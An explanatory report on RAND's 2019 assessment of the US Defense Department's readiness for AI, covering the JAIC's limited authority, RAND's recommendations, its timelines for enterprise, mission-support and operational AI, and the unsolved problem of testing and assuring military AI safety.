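# RAND's 2019 Assessment of the Pentagon's Readiness for Artificial Intelligence

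## What did Congress ask for, and how did RAND carry out the study?

*The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, by Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, assesses how ready the US military was to use artificial intelligence (AI) widely. Congress had required a study of the subject by law, and the US Department of Defense (DoD) commissioned the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, to do one. RAND published the report in December 2019. "Posture" here means how well DoD is placed to build or buy, test, field and sustain a technology at scale.

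Within DoD, the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps, known together as the services, control most of their own programs and budgets. The department had roughly 600 AI projects in mid-2018, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, had already urged DoD in October 2016 to set up a central, well-funded organization for applied AI research, as the research group GovAI recounts in *JAIC*.

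On June 27, 2018, Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan signed a memo creating the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). He put it under Dana Deasy, DoD's Chief Information Officer, and asked it to speed up the delivery of AI tools, spread their use across the department and synchronize existing work. DoD sent Congress its first AI strategy the same month, and the law firm Covington (2018) described the JAIC as primarily responsible for coordinating and executing it. Projects under $15 million stayed with the services and agencies, Breaking Defense reported in *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018). The JAIC would coordinate larger projects but not control how the services ran or funded them, Deasy (2018) told a House subcommittee in *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure Investments and Applications*. RAND later made this lack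 of control its central complaint.

### The study in the law

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly law that sets US defense policy. The *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018) took effect on August 13, 2018, seven weeks after the memo. In Section 238, which appears in the US Code (2018) as a note under *Research and development projects*, Congress told the Secretary of Defense to coordinate the department's AI work and to name, within a year, one senior official with principal responsibility for it. That official's duties included developing a detailed strategic plan and keeping the services' AI programs consistent with the department's priorities.

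Section 238(e) required the same official to complete a study, also within a year. Congress wanted a "comprehensive and national-level review" of advances in AI relevant to the military and of DoD's competitiveness in the field. It also wanted recommendations on organizing the department, recruiting and keeping talent, using research and commercial progress, setting data standards, working with other agencies, and changing the law. The official had to consult experts inside DoD, in other federal agencies, in academia, on advisory committees, and in the commercial sector. RAND's choice of interviewees closely followed this list.

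Congress set the same deadline for naming the official and for that official's study, but the study started before the official was named. In December 2018, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's director (not the Deputy Secretary of the same surname), asked RAND for an independent assessment "in the spirit of" Section 238(e), as Tarraf and colleagues put it. They noted that DoD had designated him as the responsible official by October 2019, when the interviews were already over.

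His request went to RAND's National Defense Research Institute, a federally funded research and development center (a body outside the government that does long-term research for it). The institute's sponsors include the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Staff, the Navy and the Marine Corps. RAND was free to reach its own conclusions and did so, but its client was the department it was assessing.

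### From competitiveness to posture

On a plain reading, a review of DoD's "competitiveness" means comparing DoD with a competitor, and in 2018 the obvious competitor was China. At a House hearing that December, a speaker for the committee mentioned China's "whole-of-society approach" to AI just before describing the review that Section 238 required.

On January 11, 2019, the study's principal investigator and other RAND staff met the congressional staffers who had drafted the section. The staffers wanted an introspective review of whether DoD was correctly set up to build and buy AI. They did not want a ranking against near-peer rivals, although Tarraf and colleagues conceded that the statute's language "seems to suggest" one. The JAIC, as sponsor, gave the same guidance. The staffers also asked for a framework that DoD could reuse for other technologies, and they asked RAND to stay above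 the level of individual programs. They said they had plenty of reports on AI technologies and their possible military uses, though more "myth busting" would be welcome.

RAND was open about all this, and the people who draft a clause are well placed to explain what they meant by it. Still, advice given in a meeting carries less authority than the words Congress voted on. The consequence is large, because the study offers no basis for judging whether DoD was ahead of China or behind it. Comparison with rivals had been a major part of DoD's 2018 posture reviews on nuclear weapons and on cyber.

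RAND boiled the statute down to three objectives:

1. Assess the state of AI as it bears on DoD, and correct misconceptions about it.
2. Assess DoD's posture for AI, independently and looking inward.
3. Recommend actions inside DoD, engagements with outsiders, and changes in law or regulation that would improve that posture.

The team declined to define AI. Section 238 gave a working definition but also told the Secretary of Defense to produce one for DoD, and RAND's interviewees did not agree on a definition. RAND instead asked how well DoD could build or acquire, test, transition and sustain, at scale, whatever technologies fall under the AI umbrella. The demanding part was scale, which RAND took to mean moving past demonstrations, pilots and isolated uses to full deployment across the department. The team divided the question into six dimensions.

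| Theme | Dimension | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Executive view | Organization | Vision, strategy and resources; organizational structures; who holds which mandate, authority and role |
| Execution | Advancement | Research, development and prototyping; verification, validation, testing and evaluation (VVT&E), the work of showing that a system is soundly designed and meets its requirements |
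| Execution | Adoption | Buying, fielding and maintaining mature technology; revising doctrine, tactics and business processes to make good use of it |
| Enablers | Innovation | The internal culture of innovation; ways of bringing in outside ideas and outside innovators |
| Enablers | Data | Data as a resource; rules for collecting and using it; storage, computing and communications |
| Enablers | Talent | The people needed to develop, acquire, sustain and operate AI; how DoD recruits, keeps and promotes them |

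Only the data row is specific to AI, and the other five could be used to assess almost any technology, as the staffers had asked.

### Interviews, case studies and a closed annex

Work began on December 21, 2018 and had four parallel parts. The largest was a set of 68 interviews in the federal government, 59 inside DoD and nine outside it. A second set consisted of 25 interviews in industry and nine in academia. Tarraf and colleagues deliberately started these later so they could use what they had learned inside DoD to improve their questions for outsiders.

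The interviews were semistructured and lasted about an hour. Interviewers brought a protocol but could depart from it to pursue a useful topic. At least two RAND people attended each interview, one of them taking notes. They made no recordings, to encourage candor, and promised to name only organizations, not individuals. These measures probably led to franker answers, but they also mean that outsiders can't check a finding against what a particular official said.

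Each of the 102 interviews concentrated on one or two of the six dimensions, depending on the interviewee's job, so the findings on any one dimension draw on fewer than 102 interviews. RAND said it aimed to cover a wide range of topics rather than ask many people one narrow question.

Within DoD, the team looked for leaders with a stake in AI, at similar levels in each service, along with researchers and program managers. Outside DoD, it went to seven universities and 16 companies and institutions. The latter included Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir, four large defense contractors, two consulting firms, three investment banks and two hospitals. RAND included banks because large ones use AI for a range of purposes that RAND considered roughly parallel to the military's. It included hospitals because, like DoD, they run a mix of computer systems from several contractors, and some have centers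 where AI researchers work beside the doctors who use their tools.

The third line of work was six historical case studies:

- DoD's own history with AI
- software development in DoD
- DoD's posture for cyber
- the offset strategy, the Cold War effort to answer larger Soviet forces with better technology
- the adoption of unmanned aircraft
- Big Safari, an Air Force program that modifies aircraft for special missions

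RAND chose the cases by asking its own staff for suggestions and picking a set that covered all six dimensions. For each case, the researchers drew up a timeline, wrote a narrative and extracted lessons. They did not compare the cases with one another because they had started without a theory that predicted where the cases should agree or differ. The cases can therefore illustrate a point or suggest a remedy, but they can't show that some factor generally causes DoD to succeed or fail with a new technology.

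The fourth line was the only quantitative one. The team reviewed DoD's AI investments using raw program data that the department's cost-assessment office had gathered for the 2019 and 2020 budgets. RAND put the review's methods, findings and recommendations in an annex that it did not release to the public. The public report is therefore qualitative, and its readers cannot test its judgments about resources against the spending figures.

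### How notes became findings

The interviews produced several hundred pages of notes. The team used a program called Dedoose to label, or "code," passages so that it could pull together everything said on a topic. The labels formed a tree with eight main branches, one for each dimension plus one for how interviewees understood AI and one for legislation. The lead interviewer first marked passages by branch. The researcher responsible for each dimension then went through the marked passages from all the interviews and added finer labels. In a third, looser step, the leads wrote memos on themes they had noticed outside the tree.

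One person did all the fine coding for each dimension. Tarraf and colleagues said this removed any worry about intercoder reliability, the degree to which two people label the same passage in the same way. A single coder is likely to be more consistent than several, but a second would have shown how much the labels depended on who did the coding.

The later steps relied on judgment, as RAND acknowledged. The team decided which themes mattered, sometimes giving weight to a view that few people had voiced. It also decided whether common opinions were correct. For instance, many interviewees treated verifying AI as the same as verifying ordinary software, but the team's technical staff rejected that view. The team also chose between conflicting opinions and decided which lessons from banks or aircraft programs applied to military AI. Using expert judgment in this way was reasonable, and better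 than just counting opinions. But RAND's account of its method gives no scale or threshold for calling a dimension "challenged", so another team with the same notes could have reached a milder or harsher verdict.

### The limits of the method

RAND assumed that DoD should be scaling AI, rather than adopting a few AI tools where they had proved useful. Tarraf and colleagues stated this assumption openly and traced it to the language of Section 238 and to a Defense Innovation Board recommendation that had called AI transformational. The coding reflected the same assumption, with a label for "Why DoD should be posturing for AI" but none for whether it should. A department that had chosen to go slowly would look badly prepared by this standard.

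The sponsor also excluded ethical principles from the study because the Defense Innovation Board was already drafting some, which it approved on October 31, 2019. RAND could therefore examine whether DoD was able to show that an AI system works safely, but not which systems the department ought to build.

RAND acknowledged several gaps in its sample. It did not interview the national laboratories, other federally funded research centers or university-affiliated ones. It also listed the intelligence community as missing, though it did interview that community's research agency, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity. Access and availability influenced who took part, especially in industry, and RAND acknowledged that the sample might be biased. Though RAND did not single this out, it interviewed only one of the combatant commands, which direct US forces in operations. That was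 Transportation Command, so the people who would use AI in combat had little direct input into the study.

The JAIC sponsored the study and was among the organizations interviewed, and several of the study's questions concerned the JAIC's own powers. Breaking Defense cautioned readers about the center's role when it reported the results in December 2019. RAND had the report reviewed by three of its own experts and by Frank Kendall, a former head of acquisition at DoD. Their review was a real check on quality, but it does not remove the concern about the JAIC's role.

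In the main text, RAND dated the government interviews between April 3 and August 29, 2019, but in the methods appendix it dated the first one to February 27, and it did not explain the difference. This does not affect the findings, but some of the evidence may be five weeks older than the main text implies. RAND said it had no reason to think that later events had affected its conclusions, though it acknowledged that the status of particular initiatives might have changed.

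The report was originally due to Congress on August 13, 2019, but DoD asked for more time and the deadline moved to November 26. RAND published it on December 17, according to C4ISRNET's *The Pentagon lacks a coherent vision for AI* (2019). A research brief with almost the same title, *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, came out on January 26, 2021. It summarizes the 2019 report without new interviews, and its forecasts also start from 2019, so it is not evidence of how ready DoD was for AI in 2021.

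RAND saw "some positive signs", but its overall verdict was that DoD's posture in AI was "significantly challenged across all dimensions" of the assessment.

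## Why did RAND conclude that the JAIC could not do its job?

In assessing DoD's organization, RAND criticized most sharply how the department had set up the JAIC. Tarraf and colleagues thought DoD was right to create a central body for AI, but had given it an enormous job without the power, plan or assured funding to do it. They wrote that DoD had made it "exceedingly difficult for the JAIC to succeed in its assigned mandate," though they did not say it was certain to fail.

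### A mission that people understood differently

In its 2018 AI strategy, DoD promised to use AI to transform "all functions of the Department" and made the JAIC the focal point for doing so. The JAIC had to speed up the delivery of AI tools, build a shared technical foundation, help plan and govern AI across the department, and recruit and train experts. RAND summarized these tasks as a single mission to scale AI and its impact across DoD. A mission this broad is hard to plan around because it doesn't specify which uses of AI come first or how much would count as success.

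The strategy's public summary also had no baselines (measures of where things stood at the start) and no metrics for tracking progress. RAND wanted both so that DoD could judge its progress and keep expectations realistic. The JAIC could also use them to show results, which it would need to keep senior leaders' support for years.

Interviewees disagreed about what the JAIC was for. Officials in the Chief Information Officer's office, which ran it, were clear about most of its work, but RAND could not learn from them how far the JAIC was meant to synchronize other organizations' programs. Elsewhere in government, some people wanted the JAIC to be a store of information and best practices. Others wanted a center of excellence with few powers, and still others wanted a field agency reporting directly to the Secretary or Deputy Secretary. Sometimes people in the same organization gave very different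 answers.

DoD interviewees agreed more about the Joint Common Foundation, the JAIC's planned set of shared data, tools and computing platforms. They liked the idea and offered long lists of what they wanted from it. They were less enthusiastic overall about the JAIC's "national mission initiatives", its own projects on problems such as predicting when helicopters will need maintenance.

RAND grouped these problems under a lack of "visibility", but it did not think better publicity would fix them, because DoD had not decided what it wanted the JAIC to be. Press coverage added to the confusion. When DoD founded the center, Breaking Defense reported that it would have "oversight over almost all service and defense agency AI efforts", which suggests much more power than it had.

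Only four of the nine academics interviewed mentioned the JAIC and seemed to know of it. This is weaker evidence than it seems because RAND had not made the JAIC a specific topic of those interviews, so some of the other five may have known about it without bringing it up. The center was also only about a year old. An industry interviewee made a stronger criticism, saying that DoD presented the JAIC as the face of its AI work, but that money is a source of power inside DoD and the JAIC had little budget of its own and no say over other organizations' budgets.

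### Coordination without control

RAND's main argument was that the JAIC lacked the authority to do its job. It had no directive authority, which is the power to order other parts of DoD to start, change or stop an activity. It also had no budget authority, which here means the power to direct or block other organizations' spending.

The JAIC had only the coordinating role that the June 2018 memo gave it over AI initiatives above $15 million a year. The memo also "highly encouraged" the services and other parts of DoD to collaborate with the JAIC when they started new AI work of any size. The JAIC's director had to keep an accounting of DoD's AI initiatives, and DoD would review the $15 million threshold annually.

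RAND found no way for the JAIC to enforce any of this. Several DoD interviewees confirmed that the JAIC could not redirect a program's money or halt a program that ran against the strategy. It could keep a catalogue of AI initiatives, but RAND did not see how that would help to scale AI. The catalogue was also unreliable, because DoD had no consistent way of deciding what counted as an AI initiative. DoD budgets did not show AI separately when it was a small part of a larger system, so an expensive piece of AI work inside a weapons program might never appear in the catalogue.

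DoD chose this arrangement deliberately. In *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, the JAIC's director, Jack Shanahan (2019), told Congress, as Deasy had before him, that the JAIC would not control the services' projects or funding. He expected coordination to get projects to use common tools, manage data well, test rigorously and share lessons. He also said the JAIC would take on a greater role in the services' AI programs over time, "when properly resourced". DoD's leaders were relying on influence to be enough at first, but RAND thought it would not be.

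The memo's terms and the two officials' testimony are public, so readers can confirm the factual part of this finding, that the JAIC lacked control, without relying on anonymous interviews.

Shanahan became DoD's senior official for AI in October 2019. But according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI Efforts Disorganized*, published the day RAND released its study, the JAIC could still give the services only "guidance" and had no control over their AI spending.

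### Plans, people and money

RAND also faulted the JAIC for having no five-year road map. The people RAND interviewed in industry had recommended such plans, broken into one-year goals and open to revision. They had seen companies fail by launching isolated "pet projects" that served no overall vision and were hard to expand. RAND thought a road map would help the JAIC choose its mission initiatives and explain why they mattered. But the JAIC could not write a useful one until somebody defined its objective more precisely than "scale AI."

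The JAIC's staff was small and unstable. At first, most were officers on loan from the services for six months, and at the time of the interviews the JAIC expected 70 percent of its personnel to turn over. It had secured 75 posts for fiscal year 2020 (59 civilian and 16 military), or about one for every eight of DoD's roughly 600 AI projects. It drew many applicants for policy jobs but few for technical ones.

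Some of these problems were normal for a new office, and DoD was already addressing them. The next group of officers on loan would stay for 12 months. The JAIC had also hired a chief science officer, a chief technology officer and a chief of acquisitions, all with significant experience.

RAND was less consistent about the JAIC's funding. In the body of the report, Tarraf and colleagues said they had "no basis to judge" its amount. They worried about how long the funding would last and how certain it was, since companies that had scaled AI had usually committed large sums for years. They also could not determine whether the JAIC could submit its own request in DoD's multiyear budget process.

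In the summary, however, they said that DoD had failed to provide the JAIC with "resource commitments". That fits the body of the report if "commitments" means long-term promises, but many readers probably took it to mean that the JAIC was short of money. Tarraf also described the problem that way in FedScoop's *Pentagon lacks tools, support to scale AI, says RAND report*, saying the center lacked the "authorities or resources" it needed. In their 2021 brief, Tarraf and colleagues again listed resources among the things the JAIC had not received.

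The public report does not support this stronger claim. RAND's unpublished annex on AI spending may contain evidence for it, but the public figures show fast growth. The JAIC started with $93 million, and DoD requested $268 million for it for fiscal year 2020, as FedScoop reported. Whether that was enough depends on what the JAIC was supposed to do, which DoD had not decided.

### The services' own AI bodies

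A weak JAIC would have mattered less if the services' own AI organizations had been strong. But RAND found that the Army's had limited powers, and it could not determine what powers the others had.

| Service | AI body in 2019 | Leader | What RAND found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | AI Task Force, within Army Futures Command | A brigadier general | Apparently modeled on the JAIC, with limited ability to direct AI projects across the Army |
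| Air Force | A cross-functional team | A captain, as co-leader, who was about to move on | Helped set up a research partnership with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; authority unclear |
| Navy | AI Task Force | A rear admiral who was also chief of naval research | Precise role and authority unclear |
| Marine Corps | AI Task Force | A senior civilian official | Looked for solutions to specific problems and worked on policy; authority unclear; apparently not asked to deal with the JAIC |

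The Air Force chose a captain, a fairly junior officer, to co-lead its team, and RAND took this as a sign that the service was not making a significant effort to centralize. Part of the Army's problem was that its task force sat in the command responsible for future weapons and concepts, while much of the Army's office-type AI would probably belong to a different organization.

RAND said in a footnote that it could not confirm that the Navy's task force existed, but it described the task force's leader and work in an appendix. If researchers with this much access could not establish whether the task force existed, officials in other parts of DoD could easily have been confused too.

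The Army and the Air Force had published AI strategies, but neither included metrics. The Army's strategy focused on AI for military operations, while the Air Force's focused on data and infrastructure. RAND pointed out how much the two differed, but did not show whether this was due to poor coordination or to the services having different needs.

### What RAND recommended

RAND made four strategic recommendations, labeled S, and seven tactical ones, labeled T. In S-1, it advised DoD to align the authorities and resources behind AI with the mission of scaling it, and offered two ways to do so.

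Option 1 was to strengthen the JAIC by giving it authority over the services' budgets and workforces for this purpose. DoD would probably need help from Congress to do this.

Option 2 would work within DoD's existing structure. The JAIC's director would chair a council with one AI leader from each service. Each service would also create or strengthen its own central AI organization, with enough authority to coordinate and invest in AI across the service. The JAIC would gain no power to command the services, so when persuasion failed, it would have to turn to the Deputy Secretary, who already had that power.

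Under either option, the director would present at least once a year to the Deputy's Management Action Group. In this senior forum, the Deputy Secretary, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the heads of the services consider DoD's largest management and resource questions.

RAND also described a more modest fallback, in which the JAIC could set policy and standards, develop centers of excellence and spread best practices. RAND thought DoD might make "meaningful, if slower, progress" this way, but that this work alone was unlikely to change the department rapidly.

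Four of the tactical recommendations dealt with the same problem:

- **T-1:** The JAIC should write a five-year road map with baselines and metrics. RAND suggested starting with enterprise AI, meaning office systems such as those for finance and personnel, because the technology was closest to ready.
- **T-2:** Each service's central AI organization should write a road map of the same kind.
- **T-3:** The JAIC and its partners in DoD should review all of the department's AI investments once or twice a year, looking for gaps and for work to redirect.
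- **T-4:** The JAIC should hold a regular technical workshop where people running AI programs across DoD could compare notes.

DoD could carry out T-1 and T-4 without settling who controlled the services' money. The value of T-3 depends heavily on what DoD did about S-1, because someone without authority over the work in a portfolio could review it but not redirect it.

### How the options would work in practice

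Suppose the Army starts a $20-million-a-year AI project to predict when its trucks will break down, and the Marine Corps already has a project that does nearly the same thing. Deasy had promised Congress that the JAIC's coordinating work would avoid this sort of duplication, among other benefits.

Under the 2018 memo, the Army has to coordinate with the JAIC because the project costs more than $15 million a year. The JAIC adds the project to its list, tells the Army about the Marine project and suggests that the two share data and software. If the Army replies that its trucks are different and carries on, the JAIC can complain to its superiors but cannot stop the project. If the Army had run two $10 million projects instead, the memo would not have required it to coordinate.

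Under Option 1, the JAIC could block the Army's spending or make the two services combine their work. The details would depend on the law, which RAND did not draft. The JAIC could also do more harm, because it might cancel a project the Army needs if Army trucks really are different.

Under Option 2, the Army's own AI organization should spot the overlap early, because it would review the Army's AI investments. If it doesn't, the Marine representative can raise it in the council. The JAIC's director chairs the council but cannot overrule the Army, so an unresolved dispute goes to the Deputy Secretary, who can order a merger. This seems workable for a few important disputes but clumsy for dozens of small ones. RAND asked for only one guaranteed hearing a year, and by then the Army might have spent most of its first $20 million.

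### Was the case for centralization sound?

RAND concluded that there was "value in, if not strict necessity of," a centralized effort, based mainly on the experience of companies. Interviewees said that where AI had transformed a company, top management had ordered the change, a central team had usually led it, and the company had committed money for the long term. One interviewee thought that spreading the work out too early would probably have hurt. RAND also cited research on organizational change that supports the need for backing from the top.

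That is a reasonable inference, but RAND was right to hedge it, because it rests on a small number of interviews and RAND did not compare companies that centralized with similar companies that did not. Some of the companies it interviewed already had AI skills spread across the business before they set up a central team, so central control did not get them started. When RAND asked why such efforts fail, the reasons it recorded were a lack of vision, disconnected projects, too little infrastructure and a lack of long-term commitment, but not a central team with too little power over the other divisions.

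Tarraf and colleagues conceded that it might be better to compare DoD with a large conglomerate than with an ordinary company, because the services have a long history of independence. Congress had recently increased that independence through a reform that took effect in February 2018. The reform broke up the office that had overseen acquisition for the whole department and returned much of the power over buying to the services. RAND acknowledged that Option 1 ran against this policy and offered Option 2 for that reason. Option 2 better fits the department RAND described.

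Some of DoD's technical staff were also wary. They told RAND that AI researchers in different parts of the department coordinated mostly through personal contacts. Some thought this worked fairly well, while others thought too much information went unshared. They were generally open to more formal channels, but only if participants benefited from them. They warned that an effort would fail if it was simply imposed from above or if it centralized decisions about research. RAND reported this warning in an appendix but did not address it in its argument for S-1. The warning was about research rather than fielding finished systems, so it does not rule out the proposal, but it does suggest that the workshop in T-4 might win more cooperation than new powers would.

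RAND's history of software in DoD supports the same conclusion. The department had a record of fixating on processes and standards at the expense of delivering anything. A stronger JAIC could have repeated that mistake, as could the weaker, standards-setting version in the fallback option.

RAND's reasoning has another gap. RAND assumed that the JAIC had to be able to perform every role DoD had assigned to it, which would plainly require more authority. But DoD could instead have given the JAIC a smaller job, as the fallback in effect does. RAND has strong evidence that the JAIC's powers did not match its mission, but much weaker evidence that DoD should have fixed the mismatch by adding power.

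### The sponsor's interest

The JAIC sponsored the study, which Breaking Defense said "unsurprisingly" recommended more power for the JAIC. The outlet respected RAND's scholarship but said RAND was not known for challenging the basic premises of DoD's questions.

This concern is fair, but there is a lot of evidence against it. Kendall, the former acquisition chief who reviewed the report, was well placed to judge a proposal about power over the services. RAND also criticized its sponsor for having no road map and no precise objective. Most importantly, it offered Option 2, under which the JAIC would chair a council it did not control and the services would build up their own AI organizations. A study written only to enlarge the JAIC would probably not have included that option or the fallback.

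Still, reviewers can more easily check whether conclusions follow from the evidence than correct for the choice of question. RAND asked how to help the JAIC succeed, and both of its main options kept the JAIC at the center of DoD's AI work. It did not examine whether another office should lead, and it left other governance models to further study.

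## What did RAND say about the readiness, testing and safety of military AI?

Tarraf and colleagues thought DoD could use some AI widely within five years, but mainly in office systems. They expected wide use in most combat systems to take more than ten years, partly because nobody had a dependable way to show that these systems would work safely.

RAND described the technology as it stood in 2019. The progress it discussed was mostly in deep learning, in which a program called a neural network learns patterns from large numbers of examples. Typically, people label example images ("cat", "not a cat"), and a network trained on them then classifies new images. RAND also covered deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. Such programs had beaten champions at Go and StarCraft II, but RAND reported serious doubts about their use outside games and simulations.

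### Four factors and three classes

RAND placed each military use of AI on a spectrum according to four factors:

- how much control DoD has over the setting in which it develops and uses the system
- how much data, computing power and communications bandwidth are available
- how fast the system must produce an answer, from days to real time
- how much harm a failure would do, and whether people could recover from it

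Two tasks that look alike to a user can differ greatly in feasibility. RAND compared finding cats in web photos, from a desk in the Pentagon, with finding missile launchers in satellite images in real time during a battle. Both tasks are object recognition, but the cat task has a ready-made set of labeled photos, plenty of computing power and no enemy trying to hide the cats. RAND considered the cat task feasible in 2019 and the launcher task possibly not.

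The factors are independent in principle but tend to move together, so RAND simplified the spectrum into three overlapping classes.

| Class | Typical conditions | RAND's examples | Forecast for use at scale, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | Controlled setting, ample resources, relaxed pace, recoverable failures | Systems for finance, personnel and health records | Up to five years |
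| Mission-support AI | In between | Project Maven, which helps analysts search drone video; logistics planning | Five to ten years |
| Operational AI | Hostile and changing setting, scarce resources, fast pace, grave failures | Patriot air defense, the Navy's Aegis combat system, the Skyborg prototype | More than ten years |

RAND put health records in the enterprise class, where failures should do limited lasting damage, but a system that dropped a patient's drug allergy from a record could kill someone. Officials who used only these simplified classes might miss that risk, so the four factors are the better guide.

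### How the forecast looks in late 2026

RAND's forecast was a rough rule of thumb that assumed DoD would invest adequately in all three classes from 2019 onward. It concerned scaling the recent advances across DoD, not fielding the first system, since the military had already been using Patriot and Aegis for decades. RAND also expected exceptions, for instance in electronic warfare or where a system's failure would do less harm than having no system.

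The order of the classes had wide support. In 15 of RAND's government interviews, people said enterprise AI was closest to deployment, and in three they saw easy gains in all three classes. No interviewee expected operational AI to reach scale first. But one said it might face less red tape, because changes to warfighting get through DoD's bureaucracy more easily than changes to business processes.

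The dates were less well supported. RAND chose five-year windows partly because companies plan that way, and did not derive them from how long earlier technologies had taken. It also warned that breakthroughs in AI are hard to predict.

Counting from 2019, RAND's forecast period for enterprise AI ended in 2024. The period for mission-support AI runs until 2029, and the operational forecast covers the years after that. Widespread use of AI-guided weapons in late 2026 would contradict the operational forecast, but a few in service would not. The enterprise forecast is hard to judge even though its period has ended, because RAND never said how much use counts as "at scale". RAND also based its dates on a view of AI centered on labeled data and image recognition, before generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) became prominent, so they deserve little weight in planning today.

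### Commercial aims and military ones

RAND thought DoD could adopt many office tools from companies, but it warned that commercial AI is often optimized for goals that don't suit military work. Its example used two measures, precision and recall. In a search for missile launchers, precision is the share of flagged objects that are launchers, and recall is the share of all launchers that the system flags.

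Lisa Porter, a senior DoD research official, told Congress in December 2018 that commercial search tools favor precision over recall. This suits web users, who want good results at the top of the page and rarely care about good pages the tool left out.

The figures here are invented to illustrate the problem, because RAND gave none for its launcher case. Suppose a set of satellite images contains 100 launchers, and DoD can choose between two systems.

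| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Objects flagged | 60 | 300 |
| Real launchers among them | 57 | 95 |
| False alarms | 3 | 205 |
| Launchers missed | 43 | 5 |
| Precision | 57 ÷ 60 = 95% | 95 ÷ 300 = 32% |
| Recall | 57 ÷ 100 = 57% | 95 ÷ 100 = 95% |

RAND's reasoning favors System B if human analysts check every flagged object, although System A is much better by the commercial standard. Analysts using System B would check 205 false alarms, but System A would miss 43 launchers that the enemy could then use.

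This conclusion depends on analysts checking what System B flags. If a weapon fired automatically at everything the system flagged, it would hit 205 things that were not launchers. Testers can therefore learn little from a score until they know what the system will be used for and who will check its output.

RAND also noted that commercial image classifiers need retraining as their data change and usually depend on a connection to distant cloud computers, which troops might not have. Training images from battlefields might be scarce, and nobody knew whether artificial ones would be good enough. Developers had to handcraft many deep learning systems, each for a single task, so success at one task often did not carry over to another. The systems were also brittle, since a small, deliberate change to an image could fool them.

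### Why nobody could show that AI was safe

RAND's central finding was that verification, validation, testing and evaluation (VVT&E) of AI was "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications", particularly those that could endanger lives.

RAND's finding is about assurance, meaning whether anyone can show that a military AI system is safe. RAND did not measure how often these systems failed, and a system can be safe without such proof. The finding matters less for a tool that sorts invoices than for one that helps choose targets, so RAND could still call enterprise AI nearly ready.

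RAND called verification and validation for machine learning "largely uncharted territory". Engineers usually check safety-critical control systems with mathematical proofs or large numbers of simulations. Proofs can be very convincing, but they generally do not scale to large, complicated systems. Simulations can handle more complexity, but there is no good theory of how much confidence a given number of successful runs should provide. Both methods also cover only what the engineers thought to include, so if nobody modeled dust on a camera lens, neither will reveal how dust affects the system.

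RAND considered software testing an unsolved problem and only a small part of testing AI, though many interviewees had confused the two. In an ordinary program, people write the rules, and testers can compare the code with them. A neural network gets its rules from training data. If developers train a launcher detector only on photos of deserts, the code may run perfectly, but the detector may still miss every launcher in a forest. Testers therefore have to check the training data as well, and RAND conceded that nobody yet knew exactly what verifying a data set would involve.

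Two interviewees noted that a system also has to be tested again each time it is retrained, and RAND wrote that some fielded systems might need retraining every few days or even every few hours. If developers add forest photos to the detector's training data, for example, it may work better in forests but worse in deserts, and the old test results no longer apply to the version that troops are using.

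Several people in industry suggested watching a system while it runs, as a practical alternative to proving in advance that it works. RAND pointed out that this makes three assumptions:

1. People can detect a fault early enough.
2. The consequences of the fault are manageable.
3. Taking the system offline is an option.

A company can often meet these conditions. If its advertising software goes wrong, it can switch the software off and accept a small loss. But if a ship's missile defense fails to recognize an incoming missile, the crew may learn of the fault only when the missile hits. Even if they notice earlier, switching off the system leaves them with less protection. Monitoring is still useful in war, but it is a weak substitute for knowing beforehand how the system will behave.

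### How widely experts agreed

In 16 government interviews, people reported that the field had no reliable methods for verification, validation, testing and evaluation of AI. RAND called this a consensus among its technical interviewees, though it did not say how many it had asked. Five of the seven technical academics it interviewed also raised the subject as a concern. One government interviewee suspected that the biggest AI companies had better methods that they kept secret. RAND's industry interviewees also described the problem as unsolved, though they might not have disclosed secret methods. Even so, agreement across government, universities and industry is stronger evidence than the 16 government interviews alone.

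RAND asked eight people about adversarial attacks, meaning deliberate attempts to fool an AI system. All eight considered these attacks a serious problem with no clear technical solution, and some predicted an endless "cat-and-mouse game" between attackers and defenders. One worried less about precise tricks than about attacks that confuse a system, so that neither its operator nor the attacker can predict what it will do.

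Only one interviewee wanted DoD to take more risks with AI whose safety it could not guarantee. RAND did not develop this view, but one can reasonably argue that waiting also leads to deaths if the existing alternative is worse. RAND had accepted much the same point when it allowed for exceptions to its forecast. The argument is strongest where DoD can at least estimate how often the new system fails, which again requires better testing.

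### What RAND recommended

In strategic recommendation S-2, RAND advised DoD to advance the science and practice of VVT&E, working closely with industry and universities. The JAIC would coordinate the effort with DoD's research, acquisition and operational test offices, and keep Congress informed. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the services' laboratories would work on the underlying science, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology would help develop national standards. Because DoD was already deploying AI, RAND wanted interim guidelines and best practices, though ideally the science would come first.

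Recommendation T-5 said that every funded AI effort should include money for verification, validation, testing and evaluation (VVT&E), including any test infrastructure it critically needed. RAND wanted developers to think about testing from the start. However, it set no minimum share, so a program could comply with a token sum. T-5 also depended on S-2, because programs could not buy reliable methods that did not exist yet.

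RAND also found few channels between the people who build AI in DoD and those who use it. In T-6, it recommended that all DoD agencies create or strengthen such links. For enterprise AI, it suggested focus groups of users in areas such as finance or health care. For the other two classes, it suggested that each service set up an experimental unit to try out new technology, including AI, from the concept stage onward. This would also help with testing, since the analysts who have to check System B's 205 false alarms are best placed to judge whether that is too many.

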